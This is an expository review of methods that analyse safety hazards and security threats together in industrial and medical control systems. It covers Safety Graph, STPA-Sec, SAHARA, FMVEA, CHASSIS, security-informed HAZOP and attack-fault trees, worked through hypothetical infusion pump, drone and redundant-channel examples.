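Podder and colleagues tried the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark for testing control systems. It represents a chemical plant with a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper. The plant was simulated, and its control network ran on virtual machines. The model had 19 attack nodes and 32 faults. Each fault had its own event tree with five or six barriers, for a total of about 190 barriers. The failure of most concern was a reactor rupture.

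Using only the attack graph and the fault tree, the planner found a path from the plant's office network to an initial pressure fault but not to a rupture. It found a path to a rupture once the event trees were included. The procedure for a failed pressure sensor required staff to inspect the control logic from an engineering workstation that was normally off the network. Connecting the workstation satisfied the preconditions for further attack steps, which in turn satisfied those for the faults that led to the rupture. The response could still have looked like a normal recovery to the operators.

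The inspection is hard to place among the four relations because they don't show the order of events. It helps safety and weakens security, so an analyst who compared measures in pairs would call it antagonism. That label leaves out what happens later, when the weakened security defeats safety.

When Podder and colleagues changed the model so that staff skipped the inspection, the path disappeared. But in the same model, an operator who omitted several barriers ended up with contamination, so this is not a good reason to skip safety checks. Podder and colleagues recommend keeping the workstation isolated during the inspection or adding controls on its connection. After they added this to the model, a checking program confirmed that the original path no longer worked. To show that no path remains, an analyst has to run the planner again on the altered model, which they describe as part of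 their method.

Several assumptions limit the result. The attacker starts with a foothold in the office network and uses only known vulnerabilities, so the analysis omits unpublished flaws. The plant's configuration stays fixed, so any new patch or connection requires a new analysis. The model also sets in advance whether each barrier operates, whereas real operators hesitate and improvise. Experts must ensure that all three models use the same words for the same condition, because a mismatch could hide a path. Podder and colleagues replayed the planner's path step by step on their test bench, which is good evidence that the steps fit together there, but they have not tried the method on a working plant. The method also doesn't estimate how probable a path is, so one that depends on ten unlikely events counts the same as one that depends on two.

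The contrast between the two runs also results partly from their inputs. Without the event trees, the model contained no statement that the workstation was online, so the planner could not have found a path through it. A security analyst who knew that staff sometimes connected the workstation could have added this to an ordinary attack graph and found the same route. Safety Graph's advantage is that it takes such temporary connections from the safety procedures, which a security analyst may never have read. Podder and colleagues compared their method with earlier models, not with human analysts, so an experienced team might have spotted the workstation anyway.

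## How are hazards and threats analysed together?

Safety Graph is one of many methods for studying faults and attacks together, and most of the others in this section are less mathematical. In these, a group of specialists works through a diagram or a list of prompts, asks what could go wrong at each point, and writes down the answers. Several of these methods began as safety techniques and tend to be good at finding what the original technique was designed to find.

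### Ways of sorting the methods

*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) compares seven methods, each already tried on an example involving a control system. Five are sequential, meaning that analysts assess safety and security in a fixed order. These include SAHARA and three methods based on tree diagrams. The other two, FMVEA and CHASSIS, are non-sequential, so the order doesn't matter. In FMVEA, for example, analysts enter failures and threats in the same table. The order can affect what analysts find. With the tree-based methods, they draw the failures first and then attach attacks to them, so the tree has no place for an attack that causes a harm nobody listed.

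Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević sorted methods by purpose in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*. Their search of four databases for 2012 to 2017 returned 13,711 results, of which they kept 33 publications. Nineteen described combined approaches, which aim at a system that is both safe and secure. Fourteen described security-informed safety, which considers security only as far as it affects safety. No publication fell into the third group, safety-informed security, which would consider safety for the sake of security. Twenty-six of the publications analysed both properties in one activity, while seven kept the analyses separate and reconciled the results afterwards.

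The empty group seems to conflict with the survey by Sun and colleagues, who describe plenty of work on "safety-based security risk analysis" and say that the reverse is scarce. The disagreement is mostly about terms. Lisova and colleagues classify methods by what the analysts want to achieve, while Sun and colleagues classify them by which analysis supplies the starting material. A method that extends a safety technique to find attacks on a chemical plant is safety-based for Sun and colleagues, but Lisova and colleagues would call it security-informed safety if its purpose is to prevent explosions. The empty group still points to a gap, because even Safety Graph, which covers openings that safety responses create, is used to find routes to a physical failure rather than to stolen data.

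### STPA and STPA-Sec

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method that Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems with a lot of software. It treats an accident as a loss of control, not just a chain of broken parts. As *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) explains, this lets analysts find accidents in which nothing fails but the components interact unsafely.

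The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides these scenarios into those where the controller gives an unsafe command and those where the controlled process doesn't properly receive or carry out a command.

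*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapts STPA to security as STPA-Sec. A team of security, operations and domain experts follows much the same steps as in STPA but also considers hostile causes. Young and Leveson wanted security analysts to concentrate less on threats and more on the vulnerable states that threats exploit. For example, a hospital can't control who wants to attack it, but it has some control over whether a forged message could kill a patient. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds that controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats.

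### An infusion pump in STPA-Sec

The following illustration is not an analysis of a real product. A hospital pump delivers a strong painkiller into a patient's vein. A nurse at a workstation sends the pump a dose rate over the hospital's network. The pump runs its motor at that rate and reports the total amount delivered, which appears on the nurse's screen.

The loss to prevent is injury to the patient. One hazard is that the pump delivers more painkiller than the patient can tolerate, and another is that it delivers too little. In the control structure, the nurse sends commands through the workstation to the pump, and the pump sends reports back. The main command is "set the rate". STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and all four can lead to an overdose here.

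| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The nurse doesn't lower the rate when the patient's breathing slows |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The nurse raises the rate for a patient who has already had the maximum dose |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A higher rate, meant for a weaker solution, arrives before anyone has changed the syringe |
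| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A short burst of extra painkiller continues after it should have ended |

In the second row, the analysts have to explain why a competent nurse would raise the rate. Perhaps the pump's reports have stopped arriving, and the screen still shows the total from an hour ago. An intruder could also replay old reports, so that the total on the screen is too low. The nurse then gives the overdose with a genuine command from an authorised account, so a system that checks only who sent the command will not detect the problem.

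The other kind of scenario starts after the nurse has acted correctly. She lowers the rate, but radio interference or somebody jamming the signal stops the command from reaching the pump. An intruder could also alter the command on its way, or send one when the nurse has sent nothing.

The analysts turn these scenarios into constraints on the design. The pump could refuse any rate above a limit that staff set at the bedside, which would protect the patient from both mistyped and forged rates. The workstation could authenticate the pump's reports and show how old the latest one is. A stricter rule would block rate increases whenever the reports are out of date, but then an intruder could leave a patient in pain by jamming the reports. This conflict is easy to see in the control diagram, because the same command can be dangerous to give or to withhold.

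### The limits of STPA-Sec

The control diagram doesn't show how an intruder would get hold of the pump's reports. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner ran into this difficulty in 2016 when they applied STPA-Sec to an automotive case. According to Lisova and colleagues' summary, they found that the guidance for identifying intentional causes wasn't clear enough and that the control loop model needed security elements. Schmittner and colleagues proposed changes to address both problems. Johnson and Kelly conclude more broadly from the same case that STPA-Sec was most useful during the concept phase and couldn't meet all the needs of co-assurance by itself.

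STPA-Sec is also weak at analysing confidentiality. Lisova and colleagues note that Young and Leveson left it out and concentrated on losses of integrity and availability. In the pump example, someone could copy the patient's prescription without changing any command or report. An analyst could add disclosure to the list of losses, but asking about unsafe commands would do little to reveal its causes.

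In *STPA-SafeSec*, Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) tried to fix several of these problems by combining STPA and STPA-Sec in one procedure, adding explicit security constraints and mapping the abstract control structure onto real components. For the pump, the arrow labelled "reports" would become a radio module, a wireless access point, a server and the workstation's software. Analysts can then ask how an intruder could compromise each one. According to Lisova and colleagues, the results also help a company choose which components to examine more closely, for example through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. However, the analysis now depends on particular equipment, so replacing the radio module means revising part of the analysis.

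A later version of STPA-Sec is also meant to get closer to the design. Slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2021) divide the work into three phases. Analysts map losses to hazards and constraints in the conceptual phase, draw the control structure and examine its commands in the architectural phase, and develop causal scenarios in the design phase. But the slides still describe the purpose as finding security requirements at the conceptual stage of development.

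### SAHARA

SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment) comes from the car industry. It combines the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, with STRIDE, a list of six types of attack that Microsoft published. Chockalingam and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Safety analysts identify the hazards and give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade that reflects how serious the risk is. They also set a safety goal and a safe state for each hazard.
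2. Analysts use STRIDE to model the possible attacks.
3. They rate each threat by the resources an attacker would need (R), the know-how the attack would take (K) and the threat's criticality (T).
4. They combine the three ratings into a security level.
5. They pass any threat with T > 2, meaning that it may violate a safety goal, to the safety analysts for further study.

The safety and security analyses in these steps are largely separate until the fifth, when the criticality rating determines which threats the safety analysts see. A company could follow the steps with very little conversation between the two groups, although Johnson and Kelly describe SAHARA as a joint brainstorming session.

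ASILs are for road vehicles, so the pump's manufacturer would need a medical equivalent for the first step. Suppose the safety goal is that the pump must not deliver an unsafely high or low dose of painkiller. The analysts then use STRIDE to consider six types of threat. The entries below continue this example.

| Type of attack | Threat to the pump | What the attacker needs | Could it violate the safety goal? |
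|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | Sends a dose rate that appears to come from the workstation | A laptop with a radio, and the pump's message format | Yes |
| Tampering | Alters the rate in a genuine command | Access to the network, and the message format | Yes |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Deletes the record of who ordered a dose | A valid login, and knowledge of the log | Apparently not |
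| Information disclosure | Copies the patient's prescription | A laptop with a radio, and modest skill | No |
| Denial of service | Floods the pump with messages so that it misses an order to lower the rate | A laptop with a radio, and modest skill | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra permissions) | Uses a maintenance account to raise the pump's dose limit | Service software, and detailed knowledge of the pump | Yes |

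The four threats marked "Yes" would have a criticality above 2 and go to the safety analysts, while the other two would stay with the security team. The third column corresponds to the ratings for resources and know-how, which help the manufacturer decide which threats to deal with first. Flooding the pump, for example, takes less knowledge than misusing its maintenance account.

SAHARA reveals two threats that the STPA-Sec analysis missed. Analysts find the stolen prescription because STRIDE has a category for it, and they find the maintenance account because the category "elevation of privilege" makes them think about permissions. The second threat matters because an intruder who can raise the dose limit defeats the main protection from the STPA-Sec analysis.

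STPA-Sec identified the replayed reports. A SAHARA analyst could list these under spoofing or tampering, but nothing in the table prompts the analyst to consider what the nurse will believe and do next. The same weakness affects the deleted record. If a second nurse uses that record to decide how much painkiller the patient can still have, deleting it could cause an overdose. The criticality rating wrongly filtered out this threat before it reached the safety analysts, so they had no chance to correct the mistake.

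None of this shows that one method finds more than the other in practice. A careful STPA-Sec team would probably have added maintenance staff to its control diagram, and would then have found the misused account.

Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos evaluated four methods in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*. They praised SAHARA's scheme for rating risks but found no clear direction on how to examine a system to find them. STRIDE supplies the six types of attack, but analysts still have to decide where in the system to apply them. Johnson and Kelly add that SAHARA takes a lot of time to organise and assumes that all participants are competent.

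### FMVEA

FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effect Analysis) extends failure mode and effects analysis, one of the most familiar techniques in safety engineering. In the original technique, engineers list the ways each component can fail, with the cause, effect and severity of each failure. FMVEA adds threat modes, which are ways a component's security can fail, and treats vulnerabilities as their causes. For the pump's radio receiver, one row might record that it gets no messages because its aerial has broken, and the next that it accepts messages from an impostor because it doesn't check who sent them.

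Chockalingam and colleagues give the calculation that follows. Analysts rate the attacker's motivation and capabilities, how reachable the system is, and how unusual it is. They then compute:

attack probability = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)

risk number = severity × attack probability

The "attack probability" is a score, not a mathematical probability, since it can be far greater than 1. Adding the ratings also hides differences between attacks. Suppose analysts rate all four factors from 1 to 3, where 3 is best for the attacker. A skilled, determined attacker facing an isolated and unusual pump would score 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. A bored amateur facing a common pump on an open network would score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The hospital could deal with the amateur by closing the network, but this would do little about the skilled attacker, who already faces an isolated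 pump. The hospital therefore needs to keep the separate ratings.

FMVEA is relatively quick because analysts can begin with a list of parts. Cioroaica and colleagues warn that the focus on individual components may lead analysts to miss critical threats to the whole system. Lisova and colleagues note that the method considers only single causes of an effect, which excludes attacks in several stages. The route through the simulated chemical plant would be hard to find with FMVEA. The faulty sensor and the newly connected workstation could each have a row, but no row would show that the first led to the second.

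### CHASSIS

CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) starts from what people do with a system. Analysts first write use cases, which describe ordinary tasks such as "a nurse changes the dose rate". They also draw sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between people and machines during each task.

Domain, safety and security experts then look for ways the task could go wrong. They use guidewords from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method process engineers use to examine deviations systematically. Applying the guideword "more" to the dose rate, they might consider a nurse who types an extra zero or an intruder who increases the number. The experts record these possibilities as misuse cases and draw new sequence diagrams for them. They then derive safety and security requirements from these and discuss any conflicts between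 the two.

That discussion is useful because the measures are still linked to the tasks they came from. In the shipping case, a use case for changing the engine mode during an emergency would have shown the security engineers why a password was a bad idea before they proposed it. But the discussion depends on who is present, and the method includes no guidance on weighing one risk against the other. Cioroaica and colleagues also note that CHASSIS gives no risk ratings and requires users to know UML, a standard notation for software diagrams.

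Reviewers disagree about how to classify CHASSIS. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis of In-vehicle Diagnostic and Software* (2020) groups it with the STPA methods because it emphasises interactions between components. Cioroaica and colleagues group it with FMVEA and SAHARA because it begins by breaking a system's behaviour into parts. Both descriptions are accurate, but CHASSIS examines only the interactions that occur in the use cases written for the analysis.

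### Security-informed HAZOP

A HAZOP can also serve as a joint analysis without the use cases. The team applies guidewords to the data that flow through each connection in a system, then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. To make the study security-informed, the organisers bring in security experts and the team includes malicious acts among the causes. They may also add security guidewords.

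Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, used this method on a Yamaha golf cart converted into a self-driving taxi for private land. They focused on the connections to its machine-learning components. One entry in their hazard log covers the loss of the camera image, which could result from hardware failure or tampering with the lens, and could make the cart stop unexpectedly. They recommended one check that the camera feed was live and another of the image quality.

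An emergency stop is usually the safe response when a vehicle can't detect its surroundings. Bloomfield and colleagues recorded frequent unnecessary stops as a hazard, and pointed out that an attacker could choose when they happen. An attacker might use false data to trigger the brake in the middle of a road junction. A study of accidental causes could also have found the unnecessary stops, but might have rated them as a nuisance because a random fault would seldom occur in the worst possible place.

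Instead of estimating how likely an attack was, the team assumed that the attacker had sophisticated skills and expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone could buy one and practise once it was on sale. This is a reasonable way to avoid inventing a probability, but it makes almost every attack credible, so it gives little help in deciding which to address first.

The golf cart study used only standard guidewords for data flows and values, and considered security when listing causes. This works because a guideword such as "no image" describes a deviation without saying who or what produced it. Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff developed the same idea in *SAFE and Secure*, where analysts separate the effect of an error on a component from its cause. A component has to cope with a missing, late or wrong message whether the cause is noise or an adversary who controls the line. But standard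 guidewords are less useful for finding an eavesdropper, since a copied message still arrives on time with the right content, so there is good reason to add guidewords specifically for security.

### The seven steps of PAS 11281

A HAZOP needs a wider process around it to decide which attackers are relevant beforehand and what to do about the findings afterwards. For connected vehicles in Britain, PAS 11281 can provide that process. This code of practice, published by the British Standards Institution as *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), defines security-informed safety as considering the impact of security risks on safety, and leaves out privacy and theft. It also repeats the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". The slogan is better as a warning than as a definition, because Ladkin's program that leaked data without affecting its safety function is a counterexample.

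Bloomfield and colleagues summarise the risk assessment in seven steps:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and its assets, and agree on the scope of the assessment.
2. Collect existing analyses, such as safety cases, and define the possible attackers, threat scenarios and risk criteria.
3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolve them and document the decisions.
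4. Carry out a preliminary risk analysis of the system's architecture, for example with a security-informed HAZOP.
5. Develop specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capabilities an attacker would need and the harm that could follow.
7. Review the defences, the uncertainties and the assumptions about attackers, and identify any further controls.

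The third step is unusual because it deals with conflicts before the detailed analysis begins. A hospital using a similar process for its pumps would have to decide early whether a nurse can override a login in an emergency. If it waited until the end, the manufacturer might already have built a login with no override. Some conflicts will appear only later, though. The hospital couldn't know in step 3 that somebody could exploit a rule blocking rate increases by jamming the pump's reports, because nobody would have proposed that rule yet.

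The golf cart study gives little evidence about how well the whole process works. Bloomfield and colleagues carried out only step 4, on a research vehicle with few security features. Some of them also worked for Adelard, the consultancy that wrote the code, so this wasn't an independent test. They still expected industry to find the code challenging, and called for more training because many of the decisions rely on expert judgement. A revised edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), came out on 7 April 2026. BSI describes it as an update to align the code with its other standards for connected and automated vehicles.

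### Repeating an analysis and acting on it

A manufacturer would like two teams that analyse the same pump to reach similar results. Cioroaica and colleagues expected FMVEA and SAHARA to produce similar results because both have strict formats, and expected STPA-Sec's results to vary most. They based this on their own experience of applying the methods to a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and copy the leader's speed. They did not have several teams repeat the work. Similar results may still be incomplete, since two teams that fill in the same table may overlook the same attack.

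Security updates are another reason to repeat an analysis. Lisova and colleagues, like Johnson and Kelly, found that existing methods make little provision for them. FMVEA has an advantage here because analysts can reuse earlier results when someone discovers a new vulnerability. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically and whenever a safety-related component changes or new threat information becomes available. For the pump, this could mean reviewing the analysis after a software patch that changes how the workstation authenticates reports, even if the dosing function stays the same.

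Chockalingam and colleagues compared seven methods. All seven help to identify risks, and five also help to estimate how large they are, but only one also compares the results with criteria for deciding which risks need treatment. With any of the others, a hospital could finish analysing its pumps and still have no rule for deciding whether to keep them connected to the network.

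## Can faults and attacks share one tree and one probability?

A hospital could more easily decide whether to keep its pumps on the network if it could compare the probability of an overdose within a year, or a similar number, against a limit. Safety engineers have long calculated such numbers from fault trees, and researchers have since added attacks to the same diagrams. The arithmetic is simple, but the usual formulas assume that the events in a tree are independent and that the probability of an attack is known, and both assumptions can be wrong.

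### Fault trees and attack trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, the top event, and works down to the simple failures that could cause it, the basic events. Gates join the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if every event below the gate happens, while an event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens. An attack tree has the same form, but its top event is an attacker's goal and its lowest level consists of attack steps.

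If the events below a gate are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the event above it has the probability

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × …

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The OR formula subtracts from 1 the probability that none of the events happens. Adding the probabilities instead would double-count cases where two events happen together.

Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, give the example of a drone that crashes into a person. It crashes if a rotor is damaged (probability 0.7) or if its trajectory goes out of control. A miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5) can put the trajectory out of control. Nobody would fly a drone this unreliable, but the figures are convenient for showing the method:

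loss of control = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

crash = 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88

Analysts also look for minimal cut sets, which are groups of basic events that together cause the top event but aren't enough if any one of them doesn't happen. The drone's tree has three, each with a single event, because every gate in the tree is an OR gate. Finding cut sets doesn't require probabilities, so they remain useful when nobody trusts the figures.

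### Adding an attack to the drone's tree

An attacker can make the drone lose messages by flooding its network with traffic. In the example, the attacker has to identify the components that receive the messages (probability 0.1) and generate the traffic (0.8), so the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian (2009), in *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees*, proposed a way to combine the two kinds of tree. The analyst takes a basic event in the fault tree and attaches an attack tree that has this event as its goal. Lost messages then have two possible causes, a poor connection and a flooding attack, and the calculation becomes

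message loss = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.08) = 0.54

loss of control = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.54) = 0.632

crash = 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.632) ≈ 0.89

The attack adds only about one percentage point, since the drone was already so likely to crash. It also adds a fourth minimal cut set, which contains the two attack steps.

The trees are easy to join wrongly. In their written version of the combined tree, Pekaric and colleagues replace accidental message loss with the attack instead of including both. This gives a crash probability of 0.78, so the drone would look safer with an attacker than without one. A later excerpt from a tree their software generated does list a poor connection as a separate cause.

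In Nai Fovino and colleagues' method, attacks always sit underneath failures, so an attack can lead to a failure but not the reverse. Kolb and colleagues point out that a fault is often the starting point for an attacker who wants something else, such as data. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) introduced a more flexible diagram, in which failures and attack steps can be combined at any gate, and used it to study the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption.

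*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) uses the example of a bank robbery, which shows why this flexibility is useful. The robber needs a disabled alarm and an open vault. The robber can hack the alarm or take advantage of a power cut, which may be an accident or a further attack. The robber can crack the vault, or a member of staff may have left it open. One minimal cut set consists of an accidental power cut and a cracked vault. A team that studied only failures or only attacks would miss this combination.

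### Two channels with the same flaw

The assumption of independence can matter a great deal when two redundant channels share a flaw, like the identical controllers in Kriaa's example. The channels sit below an AND gate because the system fails only if both do. Suppose that in a given year each channel has a 0.001 probability of failing by chance, and an attacker has a 0.0001 probability of using the flaw to disable both. The calculated probability of system failure depends on how the analyst draws the attack in the tree.

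| How the analyst draws the attack | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 1 in a million |
| Draws a separate attack under each channel | 1.2 in a million |
| Draws one attack that leads to both channels | 101 in a million |

The second row is wrong because it treats the attacks on the two channels as independent, as if an attacker who had defeated one channel would have to be lucky all over again with the other. The third row is right, but nobody can calculate it by applying the formulas gate by gate, since the events below the AND gate now share a cause. The analyst has to consider the cases with and without the attack separately:

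P(both fail) = 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101

Programs do the same for larger trees, splitting the calculation on one event after another with a structure called a binary decision diagram.

The shared vulnerability accounts for about 99% of the total. If the company bought channels that were half as likely to break down, the total would fall only from 101 to just over 100 in a million. Fixing the vulnerability would reduce the total far more, as would using different software in the second channel so that one flaw could no longer disable both.

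Accidents can also have common causes, such as a flood that reaches both channels. According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), the classical method for assessing the safety of nuclear power plants assumes that basic events are independent except in very limited cases. This assumption is more dangerous when there is an attacker, because an attacker who finds a flaw shared by two channels has a reason to exploit it.

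### Order and time

The formulas above also leave out the order of events and how long they take. Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMPs) add both. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack trees and related diagrams, credits Bouissou and Bon with inventing BDMPs in 2003 for reliability engineering. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou adapted them to security in 2010.

A BDMP looks much like a fault tree, but each basic event has its own small Markov process. This is a set of states with random moves between them, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. A pump, for example, moves from "working" to "failed" at one rate and back at another when somebody repairs it. An attack step can be idle, under way or successful.

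Some links in the diagram are triggers, which switch a process from one mode to another. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (2017) explains that the modes usually correspond to a component being on standby or in demand. A trigger can start a backup pump when the main one fails, or keep an attack step idle until the previous step has succeeded.

Suppose an attacker needs an average of 10 days to enter a plant's network and 20 days to reprogram a controller. If entry has to come first, the attack takes 30 days on average. If the attacker could work on both steps at once, and the times followed the exponential distribution that is usual in these models, the average would be about 23 days. A BDMP distinguishes between these cases, but an ordinary AND gate doesn't. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) describes the two main quantities in a BDMP as the mean time to success for an attack and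 the mean time to failure for a fault. Analysts can also use a BDMP to rank by probability the sequences of steps that lead to the attacker's goal.

The exponential distribution implies that an attacker who has spent a year on the controller is no closer to success than one who started this morning. This assumption may be reasonable for an electronic part that fails without wearing out, but it is doubtful for a person who learns from each attempt.

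### Adding defences

An analyst comparing security measures has to show what each one blocks. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding to the attack-fault tree a basic defence step and an inhibition gate that stops an event from spreading upwards while the defence is working.

Their small example has two attack steps, A1 and A2, and two component failures, C1 and C2. The system fails if C1 and A1 both happen, or if at least two of A1, A2 and C2 happen. Defence D1 blocks the first route but depends on a component that can itself fail (C3). Defence D2 blocks the second route.

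| Active defences | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| None | {C1, A1}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} |
| D1 | {C1, A1, C3}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2}, {A2, C2} |
| D2 | {C1, A1} |
| D1 and D2 | {C1, A1, C3} |

D2 removes three of the four cut sets, while D1 only makes one of them longer, but which is the better purchase also depends on how likely the events are. If C1 and A1 were common and everything else very rare, a company that could afford only one defence should choose D1.

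Soltani and colleagues then applied the method to a cloud service from the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies. The service lets satellite operators send commands and receive data without building their own ground stations. They list 22 minimal cut sets. Ten contain a single event, and six have no effective defence, including those for malware, an insider attack and human error. Another ten are pairs of events that network segmentation alone would block. One entry combines a username, a password and a human error. Another entry implies that human error is enough by itself, so the combination can't be minimal unless the two entries refer to different errors.

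*Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) adds a query language for such trees. An engineer can ask whether a cyberattack alone can cause a failure or whether a fault must also occur, and can switch individual defences on or off in the question. The paper gives example questions for the satellite service and for Gridshield, which protects the power grid by limiting how fast electric cars charge.

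Neither study assigns probabilities to the events. The Gridshield tree came from consultations with experts, and Soltani and colleagues say it shows that large attacks are unlikely without an insider. A tree can show that an attack needs an insider, but this makes the attack unlikely only if insiders are hard to recruit.

### Building the trees automatically

Drawing a large combined tree by hand is slow, and new vulnerabilities soon make it out of date. Pekaric and colleagues developed a set of programs called SAFT-GT that builds the trees from a running system. They tried it on a quadcopter in their laboratory, as a model of a drone that searches farmland for hidden animals before the harvest. The process has five main steps:

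1. The software records which programs exchange messages and which software packages they depend on.
2. It searches public databases for known vulnerabilities in those packages and builds attack trees from them.
3. A safety expert supplies a fault tree, marks the events that an attack could cause, and specifies what such an attack must be able to do.
4. The software attaches the attack trees that meet these conditions. Ready-made fragments, which security experts wrote by hand, supply the steps between a flaw in a particular package and an event such as "messages get lost".
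5. A program called Storm calculates the mean time to failure for the top event. The drone's control software can use the result when it decides whether to change its configuration.

In the quadcopter example, the software found an old version of a communication library. An attacker could send the library a specially crafted packet to flood a device with unwanted traffic, which is the attack in the quadcopter's tree.

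For the probability of an attack, SAFT-GT uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely it is that somebody will exploit a published vulnerability. The software converts each score into a constant rate per second. In days, the formula is

λ = −ln(1 − score) / 30

A score of 0.1 gives a rate of about 0.0035 a day, or an average of 285 days until somebody exploits the vulnerability. The formula spreads the score over 30 days, but the definition Pekaric and colleagues quote refers to the first 12 months after disclosure. Spread over 12 months, the same score would give an average of about nine and a half years.

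The score also concerns exploitation anywhere in the world. Criminals might exploit a flaw in thousands of web servers but never attack a farmer's drone, and somebody with a grudge against the farmer might use a flaw that nobody else exploits.

Mixing probabilities and rates causes another problem. In an excerpt from the converted tree, the rotor's probability of 0.7 reappears as a failure rate of 0.7. If this rate is per second, as in the formula for attacks, the rotor lasts 1.4 seconds on average, and no realistic attack could visibly change the result. The excerpt may only be meant to show the file format, but anyone who used it as a template would get meaningless results.

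Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute figures are unreliable and recommend tracking how they change. They also say that a falling mean time to failure indicates a more secure system, but this must be a mistake, since a shorter time to failure is worse.

Storm converted and analysed the largest combined tree, for injury to a person, in less than four seconds. That tree had 1,845 nodes and 814 gates. The whole process took about 15 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, including about nine minutes to search for vulnerabilities and about four and a half to search for software dependencies. The process is fast enough for a daily check against updated databases. It is less suitable for a drone that changes its configuration in flight, because each change requires a complete new run and the drone may land before the run finishes.

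Pekaric and colleagues also presented SAFT-GT to seven experts in a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral. They rated its applicability before hearing how the software combines the trees, which may explain some of their caution. All seven were researchers, with more experience of safety than of security, and none had used the software. These answers don't support Pekaric and colleagues' claim that the study confirms practical applicability. One participant was sceptical about relying on the calculated figures, because many successful attacks are never recorded in the databases.

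### Does an attack have a probability?

The participant's doubt is part of a broader objection. In *Risk analysis of cyber-physical systems by GTST-MLD*, Di Maio describes random component failures and intentional attacks as having intrinsically different sources. An attacker can make a drone fail when somebody is standing underneath it, whereas a worn rotor fails regardless of who is there. Attackers also adapt to defences, so last year's frequency of attacks may be a poor guide after a company changes its defences.

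An analyst can avoid some of this difficulty by calculating the conditional probability of failure given a successful attack, which doesn't require estimating how often attacks will succeed or guessing anyone's motives. The two redundant channels fail with a probability of one in a million without an attack and 1 if somebody exploits the shared vulnerability. For the drone, the probabilities are 0.88 and 1. However, a company with ten vulnerabilities and money to fix three still has to judge which ones attackers are likely to use.

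Sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the answer changes when an uncertain input does, can make that judgement easier. The attack on the two channels matters more than chance failures once its probability exceeds one in a million. Two engineers might disagree whether the probability is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but with either figure they would fix the vulnerability before buying more reliable channels. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* formalises such studies by translating a tree into a model in which some quantities can remain unknown. Sensitivity analysis helps less when the best decision changes within the range that the engineers consider plausible.

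Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives faults a probability but attack steps a cost, which can represent money, time or other resources. The result is a list of the attacker's best options, known as a Pareto front. An option is on the list if no other option is better on cost or chance of success without being worse on the other.

In a small example, a system shuts down if either of its two components stops working. Each component stops working only if it has a fault, which has a probability of 0.5, and the attacker attacks it, which costs 10.

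| Attacker's plan | Highest cost | Average cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose one component in advance and attack it | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Attack both components | 20 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Wait to see which components have faults, then attack one of those | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

By watching first, the attacker gets the same chance of success as by attacking both components, at half the maximum cost. Kolb and colleagues mention an argument from earlier work that an attack is very unlikely to cause disruption if it can succeed only when several rare, independent failures also occur. The argument is sound for an attacker who strikes at a random moment, but much less reassuring if the attacker can watch the system and wait.

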